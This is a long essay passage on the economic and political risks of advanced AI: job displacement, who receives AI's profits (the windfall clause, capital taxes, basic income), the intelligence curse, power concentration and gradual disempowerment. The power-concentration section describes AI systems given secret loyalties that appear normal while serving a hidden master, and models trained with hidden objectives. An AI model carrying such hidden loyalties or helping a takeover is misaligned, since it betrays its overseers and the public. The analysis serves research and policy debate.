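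Remote work is another possible cause. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a May 2026 working paper that attributes the shortage of junior posts to hybrid work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for working from home, the gap fell only from 18 points to 15. It also persists when technology firms are excluded, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. However, the gap is larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. AI has probably contributed, but how much is very uncertain.

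French evidence is broadly similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (Journal du Net, 2026), which covers 21- to 29-year-olds across more than 1,500 occupations, reports that these hires fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Yet fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. With fewer departures, a firm can hire less and stay the same size while becoming much harder for newcomers to enter.

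The link to AI looks weaker in Canada. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found little evidence that AI caused the decline, and hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, that employment had generally grown regardless of exposure to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada nevertheless sees signs that people may find it harder than in 2019 to get work in the most exposed occupations.

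So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment in any of these countries, though there are some worrying signs for people starting their careers. This is consistent with the early stage of almost any forecast. Many firms have only recently adopted the technology. In an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

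### When machines might do most of the work

Forecasts of much wider automation vary by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters about an AI system that could beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

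Together, these answers put the median expert's estimate at roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. That is a much slower timeline than that of 80,000 Hours, which thinks AGI could arrive by 2030. The panel may be too cautious. In the same survey, its members predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete three-to-four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, but Anthropic's Mythos model managed just over three hours before the survey had closed.

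This milestone is some way from full automation. It leaves out plumbing, nursing and most other physical work, which would need capable and cheap robots. A system that cost five times as much as a worker would also meet the definition, but it would replace hardly anybody. But wages could come under pressure long before the milestone, since labour's share of income can fall from 60% to 40% while people still do much of the work.

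### Why effective altruists have ranked job loss below takeover

The most important reason for putting AI takeover ahead of job automation is that societies can recover from job loss, since governments can support people who lose their jobs and help them retrain. This is mostly right for partial automation, though recovery is slow for the individuals involved. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian students who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss took about ten years to fade. Firms that stop hiring beginners may also be short of experienced staff a decade later.

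A recoverable loss can still be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI were certain to put a billion people out of work for ten years, and that each of those years were a fifth worse for them than it would have been. The loss would be equivalent to two billion years of life. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, a 5% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 16 billion years, eight times as much. But at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected loss is only 1.2 billion years. Someone who counts only people alive today and trusts the lowest estimates could therefore reasonably worry more about jobs. For a longtermist, extinction risk matters far more, unless job loss also changes the far future.

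Job automation might cause an irrecoverable loss if machines replace nearly all labour. People could not retrain for other work, because a machine would do any new job more cheaply too. Such an economy would be enormously productive, so they could still recover their incomes, but only if they owned some of the capital that replaced them or could make its owners share the proceeds. Workers whose labour nobody needs can't threaten to strike, and may lose political leverage in other ways. Whether the loss is recoverable would then depend on who holds power afterwards. The argument for addressing job loss later therefore works best for moderate automation and fails for the near-total automation that critics fear most.

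Job automation also ranks low because governments, unions and thousands of economists already work on employment, and politicians have a strong motive to respond when voters lose their jobs. No comparable constituency exists for preventing an AI takeover. But most of the existing effort on employment is for workers who will soon find another job. In most American states, for example, regular unemployment benefits last 26 weeks or less. A government could spend heavily on retraining and still have no plan for a country where most people's work has lost its market value. That problem is far more neglected than unemployment in general, and donors ought to assess it separately.

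Good evidence supports the historical argument that automation has always created new jobs. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. But the amount of new work varies relative to the amount that machines take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that new tasks offset almost all the displacement in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but only about half of it over the following 30 years. Past machines could also do only some kinds of work, so people displaced from farms could move to factories and later to offices. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, new tasks will not necessarily create jobs for people.

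It is also unclear what a donor could do. If the labour share fell from 60% to 40%, as in the earlier example, about $6 trillion a year would move away from workers in the United States, where GDP is around $30 trillion. No foundation could replace that, but one could try to influence the government. If $1 billion of research and advocacy raised by one percentage point the chance that the government made up the whole loss, workers would receive an expected $60 billion a year. Effective altruists would compare this with helping people who are much poorer. If a dollar is worth about a hundred times more to someone living on $600 a year than to someone on $60,000, the $60 billion a year does as much good as $600 million a year given to the very poor. The policy would have to last almost two years to do more good than giving the $1 billion to the very poor, and longer to beat GiveWell's best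 charities.

The one percentage point is a guess that nobody has evidence for. But the case for spending on AI safety relies on guesses of the same kind, so uncertainty alone can't justify treating the two problems so differently. Lobbying for compensation is also more speculative than some cheaper projects, such as designing emergency income schemes before anyone needs them. Better measurement is already possible, since Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford now publishes its employment indicators every month.

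Effective altruist groups have given some attention to the economics of AI since 2025, but have mostly not offered workers direct help. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI should support some new economic research, and 80,000 Hours has helped readers plan careers around automation. Both may be useful, but forecasts don't replace lost income, and career advice can't help everyone if the number of good jobs is shrinking. This is very little effort for a problem that the experts in the MIT FutureTech survey placed among the more likely causes of catastrophe.

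### Steering AI towards helping workers

Acemoglu thinks societies can do more than compensate people after machines replace them. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), he, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that companies and governments can choose to develop AI that makes workers more capable. A tool might help an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault or let a nurse take on work that now requires a doctor. In the task model, such tools raise output without shrinking the labour share, and may create new tasks for people.

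They don't expect the market to produce enough of these tools on its own. An employer gains from cutting its wage bill even when the saving is small and the harm to workers is large, and the American tax system strengthens that incentive by taxing labour much more heavily than equipment and software. They therefore propose evening out those taxes and publicly funding research on tools that complement workers. Governments also pay for much of health care and education, so they could ask for such tools when they buy AI for hospitals and schools.

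The payroll data offer some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Anthropic's model Claude, and separated those that hand over a task from those that ask for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. In occupations where they mostly asked for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. This is only a correlation, and the two groups of occupations probably differ in other ways too.

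The main objection is that a tool may complement workers only until it improves. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone, but eventually the person had nothing to add. An AI system that helps a junior lawyer draft contracts today may draft them unaided in a year or two, and the lawyer's corrections could help train it. Developers can't easily make a general-purpose system better at helping workers without also making it better at replacing them.

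Tools that help workers can also reduce the number of jobs. If a tool lets each accountant do twice as much, and clients want only 50% more accounting, firms need a quarter fewer accountants. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how much more people buy when the price drops. A country that discouraged automation might also lose business to one that didn't.

The proposal could still help despite these objections, because AI that complements workers for only ten years still protects them for that long. If the forecasting panel is right about 2050, steering AI this way could shape a large part of many people's working lives. If AGI arrives around 2030, tax changes will have little time to affect what companies build. But effective altruists have reason to take the proposal's overlap with takeover risk seriously. Replacing workers is one of the largest incentives companies have to build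 the kind of independent systems that worried Carlsmith, so a policy that made tools under human direction more profitable than independent agents could somewhat reduce both job loss and the risk of takeover.

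## Who receives the gains from AI

Adam Jones argues in *Alignment is not all you need* that an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants will usually enrich its owner. Suppose researchers solve alignment, and the company with the most capable AI does not want to rule over anyone. If its systems can do nearly every job more cheaply than people can, it is still unclear how everyone else will earn a living. Releasing the software to the public would help less than it seems, because whoever owns the most computing power could run the most copies.

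An AI system aligned with humanity's values, and not just its owner's wishes, might share the gains of its own accord. But a company would have to choose to build such a system and give up much of the profit, while its customers and shareholders would prefer one that follows instructions.

### What an extra dollar is worth

Effective altruists already have a standard way to value distribution. They often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, y:

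welfare = ln(y).

If well-being is modelled as the natural logarithm of income, an extra dollar adds about 1/y to the well-being of someone with income y. That is 1/1,000 for someone living on $1,000 a year and 1/100,000 for someone on $100,000, so the poorer person gains a hundred times as much. Doubling any income adds the same amount, about 0.69.

Now imagine a world that contains only these two people, and an AI boom that doubles their combined income from $101,000 to $202,000.

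| Who gets the extra $101,000 | Poorer person's income | Richer person's income | Total gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richer person | $1,000 | $201,000 | 0.70 |
| Both, in proportion to income | $2,000 | $200,000 | 1.39 |
| The poorer person | $102,000 | $100,000 | 4.62 |

The same growth does between six and seven times as much good in the last case as in the first. Growth that went entirely to the richer person would have to multiply that person's income by 102 to do as much good. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that sharing the gains makes them smaller. But an effective altruist who uses it to argue for bed nets can't consistently treat the distribution of AI's profits as a side issue, though they may still think takeover is more important.

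### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove one of the main reasons that governments and companies look after ordinary people. At present they profit from people's work and have to worry that people will vote them out, rebel or leave for another employer. A government that relies on taxing wages earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated, whereas one that relies on oil can earn nearly as much while neglecting them. Economists call the poor record of many such oil-reliant countries the resource curse.

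Drago and Laine argue that AI would spread the same incentives much more widely. As machines replaced workers, governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. A new school would no longer produce future taxpayers, and employers would no longer need to offer good pay to attract staff. People without wages would also matter less as customers. A country that taxed AI heavily to support them might fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

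They support this with a historical argument from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power then spread and economic inequality fell.

The resource curse has large exceptions, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear for their own survival. This does not much reassure Drago and Laine, because AI surveillance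 and cheap drones may make revolt hopeless.

Norway is a more encouraging exception. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that AI wealth would do less harm in an established democracy, though few countries are as well governed as Norway.

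But Norway doesn't test the case that worries Drago and Laine most, because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue and most Norwegians of working age have jobs and pay taxes. Pensioners may be a better test. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But they also paid taxes for decades, and younger workers hope for the same treatment later.

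The intelligence curse is therefore a much stronger argument about dictatorships than about democracies, unless people who lose their economic value eventually lose political influence too. Drago and Laine suggest one warning sign, a rise in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. That share was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. If it approached the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, governments would have much less financial reason to care about workers.

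### The windfall clause

One of the most detailed plans for sharing AI's profits came from within effective altruism's circle. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any historically unprecedented profits. The report came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Open Philanthropy and OpenAI helped fund it.

The payment depends on a company's annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. These are the illustrative rates:

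| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Their worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion:

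$24.12 billion + $464 billion = $488.12 billion.

About $490 billion is just under 10% of the profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, it would come to $49 each, which wouldn't replace anybody's wages. If it went only to the poorest 700 million, each would get about $700, nearly doubling the income of someone who lives on $2 a day.

The clause raises large sums only if profits are very concentrated. Suppose ten companies each earn 0.9% of gross world product. None reaches the 20% bracket, and together they donate 0.08% of gross world product. A single company with the same total profit would donate 1.6%, twenty times as much. Competition could also keep AI cheap, in which case much of the gain would go to companies that have not signed the clause.

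Signing is voluntary, but O'Keefe and colleagues think a company might agree to win public goodwill, recruit researchers or make governments less likely to seize its profits. They also argue that American law lets directors sign because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs shareholders little in expectation. That argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so the best time to ask companies to sign is while one still seems unlikely.

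Enforcement may be harder still if a company becomes as powerful as a state. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, but by April 2025, according to Drago and Laine, it was changing its structure to remove limits on its profits. It is also unclear who should spend the donations. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the public might elect some of the people in charge, but acknowledge it would be a serious challenge to gather the preferences of all humanity.

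### Taxing capital

Governments can make companies and their owners pay, whether or not they have agreed to. Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that after full automation, a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as factories, computers and robots.

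Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become more and more concentrated. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines were of limited use without extra people to run them. As the rich accumulated capital, returns on it fell and wages rose. This correction stops working once robots can run the machines.

Income would then depend almost entirely on what people own. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, and Trammell and Patel think full automation could bring a figure of about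 0.95. Inequality might keep rising even after that, since the rich tend to save more and can get into better investments.

Capital is also hard to tax, because investors can build their next robots abroad without moving the ones they already have. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, it takes about a decade to have twice as much there as in the first. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year.

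The economist Brian Albrecht replied that even a worldwide tax might fail, because people can respond by saving less. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) uses a model in which savers insist on a fixed return after tax. If they want 4% and the government takes half, they will fund only projects that earn at least 8%. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned 5% or 6%, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. In this model, workers lose in the long run even if they receive all the tax revenue, because the missing machines would have produced more than their owners required, and the surplus would have gone to workers.

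Albrecht also doubts that wages will shrink to nothing as a share of income. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at everything, that would require capital to grow without limit, which would happen only if returns stayed high enough to satisfy savers and replace obsolete equipment. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, returns must stay above 33% forever. Otherwise capital's share of income might level off at 70% or 80%.

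His warning about wages is important while most people still live on them. It matters much less close to full automation, because someone with no wages or shares gets nothing without a transfer, however many machines other people build. The model also assumes that savers won't accept less than their fixed return, which seems doubtful for billionaires who already earn more than they can spend.

Some other taxes would discourage saving less. A tax on excess profit applies only to returns above a normal level, so it would not tax the saver's 4% return. But companies would argue over what is normal and move profits abroad. Land can't be moved abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of global income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. They think a flat tax on consumption could avoid discouraging saving, but it would not stop ownership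 from becoming more concentrated.

### Public shares and a basic income

Public ownership would give people a direct claim on AI's profits. Norway's state investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. If it earned 4% a year and paid out all the earnings, each Norwegian would get about $12,000 a year, a useful sum but much less than a typical wage. A government without oil money would struggle to buy a stake that large. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a version that needs no purchase, in which a company issues new shares to a nonprofit once the company's profits pass a certain level.

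Governments could also give shares to individuals. But some people might sell them and leave their children with neither wages nor capital. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend what they own.

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without conditions. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) favour a tax-funded one as a remedy if all national income goes to the owners of capital. Paying $1,000 a month to around 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, a tenth of US GDP. Drago and Laine worry about this cost, and also that AI could eliminate office jobs, and the tax revenue from them, years before robots produce enough growth to pay for a basic income.

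A basic income is also easy to withdraw. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. An employer who cuts wages risks losing staff, but a government that cuts a basic income risks only angering voters, and may not face even that risk if it doesn't hold elections.

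Shares that people own themselves are probably safer. A government that confiscates them from the poor will alarm richer shareholders, who have more means to resist. But this protection also depends on courts and officials willing to enforce property rights.

### Countries without AI companies

Most of these remedies would share the gains only within a country. American taxes mainly benefit Americans, and Drago and Laine think any country would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners. Poor countries could also lose their usual way of becoming richer. According to Trammell and Patel, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because imported equipment and methods made their plentiful labour more productive. If machines replace that labour, a country's income will depend mostly on the capital it already owns. Poor countries' minerals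 are unlikely to make up for the loss, partly because foreigners own many of them.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health in an era of transformative AI (2026) describes how AI could leave poorer countries worse off. Factories might move back to rich countries, while AI takes over the call-centre and software work that companies now send abroad. Tax revenue from wages would shrink, weakening health and welfare systems, and the large young populations of South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa could become a burden instead of an advantage. Coefficient Giving also considers a much better outcome, in which AI achieves decades of medical progress in a few years and makes it technically possible to end global poverty quickly. Even then, someone would have to get the medicines and money to the people who need them.

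The call, open until 21 August 2026, was expected to provide $10–30 million. Coefficient Giving suggested projects such as research on how poor countries could raise taxes as wages shrink, and design work for an international institution that would share AI's benefits with the global poor. It acknowledged that the vast majority of its work on health and economic growth does not focus on the possibility of transformative AI.

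The sum is only 1–3% of what the same funder expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Early research is fairly cheap, so this may be a sensible start, but the stakes alone can't justify such a small share. Under the logarithmic formula, a person who stays at $1,000 instead of rising to $2,000 loses as much welfare as a person whose income falls from $100,000 to $50,000. If catch-up growth ended, billions of people could lose that much.

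### Would a tiny share be enough?

Many people expect growth to make the division of AI's gains much less important. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if machines did everything, a very small tax could give every living person more material wealth than we can imagine. He would gladly let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and didn't age.

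If growth is fast enough, even a small share of world output could make poor people much better off. World output is about $14,000 per person a year. If it grew a hundredfold while the population stayed the same, dividing 1% of it equally would give everyone $14,000 a year, far more than the $1,000 some people now live on. A hundredfold increase would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth, but about 156 years at 3%. The promise of abundance therefore does little for people who lose their jobs before growth speeds up.

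The remaining 99% still matters under the logarithmic formula. Dividing everything equally would give each person a hundred times as much, which counts as much as a move from $1,000 to $100,000. Anyone who finds this absurd probably thinks that extra money eventually stops mattering, which is a reasonable view but requires a different formula.

Another, simpler reason to doubt that a small share will reach everyone is that the world could already end extreme poverty with a small share of its output and hasn't done so. Giving $2.15 a day to the roughly 700 million people who live on less would cost about $550 billion a year, around half a per cent of world output.

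Zvi adds the condition that people must stay in control and be able to enforce the tax. Without any leverage, he says, whatever they receive is charity. People may not notice the difference for a long time, since a generous owner could pay them more than any law requires. But if the owner or a later heir becomes less generous, people can go to court or vote against a cut only if they hold the income by right.

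Trammell and Patel think people could keep some leverage without being useful workers, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI might spread widely. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose objections Zvi endorses, expects humans' share of useful capacity for violence to fall to zero as well. A welfare state that relied on everyone being able to threaten everyone else would also be extremely dangerous. Votes and enforceable ownership seem far better protections, provided people secure them while their work still gives them bargaining power.

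The case for dealing with distribution after the risk of takeover depends on protections against an unfair division of the gains lasting until then. If AI's owners become powerful enough to refuse a tax, an unfair division could become permanent.

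## Concentration of power in human hands

If the owners of AI became permanently powerful enough to ignore taxes, courts and elections, the result would be an existential catastrophe as effective altruists define it, since their definition includes permanent tyranny. The argument for putting takeover first therefore has a gap between steps 6 and 7. A dictator can waste the vast future in step 3 as thoroughly as a misaligned AI can, and alignment research does little to stop a dictator whose AI already does what he wants. Carlsmith's estimate can't show that takeover is more likely than such a dictatorship, because it covers only AI that seeks power itself.

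### Ruling without people's cooperation

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration and co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. She argues that large projects depend on the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Someone has to persuade all those people that the project is at least acceptable, and they can refuse, leave or talk to a journalist. If AI systems could do the work instead, a handful of people could carry out projects that almost everyone else would find abhorrent.

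In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described labour as a valuable thing that everybody has and nobody can confiscate, short of locking people up. The need for labour also limits what the rich can do with their money. A billionaire who wants a million workers has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take the job and coordinate them, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the same billionaire could buy computing power and run more copies of an AI, so wealth would turn into power much faster than it does now.

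Political power depends on cooperation too, but coups show that a few active supporters can be enough. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups win when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or inertia. Mature democracies almost never have coups, presumably because a plotter there would expect too many soldiers, officials and judges to resist. AI might therefore matter less for the coup itself than for the months afterwards, when a new ruler normally needs many people to keep working.

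Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain control of a country's military AI. A head of state might have the systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company's leaders or a foreign government might give the systems secret loyalties, so that they seem to behave normally while serving someone else. Each generation of AI might then pass the loyalty on to the next one it helps build. Or an actor with far better hacking abilities than everyone else might break into the systems.

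The evidence for secret loyalties is preliminary. Researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives, but the existing examples are very basic and easy to detect. Future ones may also be easy to find, since auditors could test a model in thousands of situations, examine its internal workings and search its training data. But a company may not give auditors access, and if it is far ahead in AI, the auditors may have only weaker models to help them. Militaries might also rush to deploy AI, and forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon system with fully autonomous AI by 2030.

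Even a successful coup would give its leader control of only one country. To become a global and permanent tyranny, the regime would also have to dominate or outlast all other countries, and probably only a country that leads in AI could do that.

### Wealth and control of information

Economic power is now too widely spread for anyone to dominate the world by being rich. No country produces more than a quarter of world output, and no company has revenue equal to 1% of it. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion a year in a world economy of about $110 trillion. But workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and a company with a monopoly on AI that could replace a fifth of their work might earn trillions.

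80,000 Hours considers whether one country or company might eventually outgrow everybody else combined. If a country starts with half of world output and grows by 20% a year while the rest of the world grows by 5%, it has 99% of the total after about 34 years. If it grows by 100% a year, it needs only seven. In the meantime it would have to give up much of its foreign trade and stop its technology from spreading abroad, and its internal factions might worry about the precedent. Since 34 years is a very long time to keep a technology secret, this route to dominance seems plausible only if growth becomes extraordinarily fast.

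Most people would lose from extreme power concentration, so they have good reason to unite against it. Hadshar worries most that they won't understand what is happening in time. Companies and governments may develop their best systems in secret, events may move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow, and the AI advisers that people rely on may subtly favour the companies that built them.

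Her profile includes an invented story about a company called Apex AI, which holds three of nine seats on a council that controls American AI development. The president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival. Economic models commissioned by the council, all running on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and let China pull ahead. Ordinary people ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from one of the two companies, and get persuasive arguments for the merger, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

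In the interview, Hadshar also imagined elections continuing. Parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and voters without jobs would back whoever offered the best handouts. People might be content because they would be getting richer, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. This resembles the intelligence curse, but voters would also have lost the information they would need to object.

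Control of information is also the least studied of these mechanisms. AI may not be much better at manipulating people than people already are, and companies with competing products may not all mislead their customers in the same direction. Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about whether power grabs, wealth or information matters most. Hadshar expects a mixture, because each makes the others easier. For instance, a rich company can buy political influence, and a company that controls the news can hide how much influence it has bought.

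All of this requires AI far more capable than today's. Hadshar said in March that if AI never improved again, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not very much about the extreme kind. Researchers who had published in top AI conferences and journals gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2116 when asked instead when all occupations would be fully automated, which suggests that nobody should rely too heavily on either date.

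Power might also stay distributed even with very capable AI. Several companies may remain close in capability and sell good models to everyone, AI may make direct democracy more practical, and people who have power today will fight hard to keep it. 80,000 Hours still considers the probability that power becomes concentrated "high enough to be very concerning". That verbal estimate is hard to compare with Carlsmith's 5%. The experts in the MIT FutureTech survey were also worried about concentration of power.

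### When nobody seizes anything

People could also lose power gradually, without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

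In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want an income, and because the customer also earns money by doing useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI does most of the work, people's wages and spending both shrink as a share of the economy, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

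Competition would push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds, and a government may likewise fear falling behind its rivals. According to the intelligence curse argument, states would also come to need their citizens less. Police officers and soldiers come from the population they control and sometimes refuse orders, which limits what a government can do even where no constitution does. Replacing them with AI removes that limit.

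Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to fix one of these systems to put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the AI's owners to pay everyone an income. This protects people from the economy, but it makes them depend on the state for everything just when they have lost the leverage that their taxes gave them over it. That is a serious problem for a basic income and another reason to prefer shares that people own outright.

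Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall below today's, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct its own future. Someone who cares mainly about welfare might reasonably consider disempowerment with good living standards disappointing rather than catastrophic.

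They also cite Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, mostly between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is far higher than most estimates of the chance of a sudden takeover, but it is one person's judgement.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into either side of the dispute about priorities, because it requires neither a coup nor an AI system that pursues power. It is closest to the passive loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* sets aside. It may enrich the owners of AI at first, but they could lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Alignment in the usual sense is not enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every system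 did exactly what its user asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a new technology threatens them. People form movements, pass laws, strike and fight each other. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, for whom technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

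Jedlička also thinks people will respond to what they expect from AI long before it happens, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He calls a sudden social break of this kind a social singularity. It might stop gradual disempowerment or change the course of history in some other way.

This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, but they mainly answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. The tobacco industry, which Kulveit and colleagues use as an example, did this and delayed regulation for decades, but did not prevent it.

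But expectations can also speed up disempowerment. Firms and students who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, which makes people easier to replace. Opposition also has to come while people still have something to withhold, such as their labor. The social conflict that Jedlička predicts should not reassure anyone worried about coups, because governments often take emergency powers during unrest.

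Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem first, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up some of the economic benefit and may lose influence to one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

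### Extinction or tyranny

In a May 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson asked whether the movement's growing interest in power concentration was justified. Extinction is permanent, whereas she expects the effects of almost everything else people do to fade. Preventing extinction therefore seems a much surer way to improve the very long run than preventing a bad regime. Human tyrants also tend to have goals that other people can help them achieve, but an AI system with alien goals might have no use for anyone.

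Hutchinson could see some good reasons for the shift. AI models have turned out to understand what people want better than many expected. Progress has been fast but fairly continuous, so ambitious people have time to see how useful controlling superintelligence would be, while governments may not have time to prepare. She also thought the American federal government was less respectful of the separation of powers, and more opposed to AI safety laws, than one might have hoped. But she suspected that some of the shift was social, because more people find power concentration plausible than extinction, so emphasising it makes allies easier to find.

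The argument that a tyranny could last relies on AI removing the things that usually end one. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death. Strikes and uprisings would have little force if machines did the work and the fighting. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Hutchinson points out, though, that technological breakthroughs have often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring many more.

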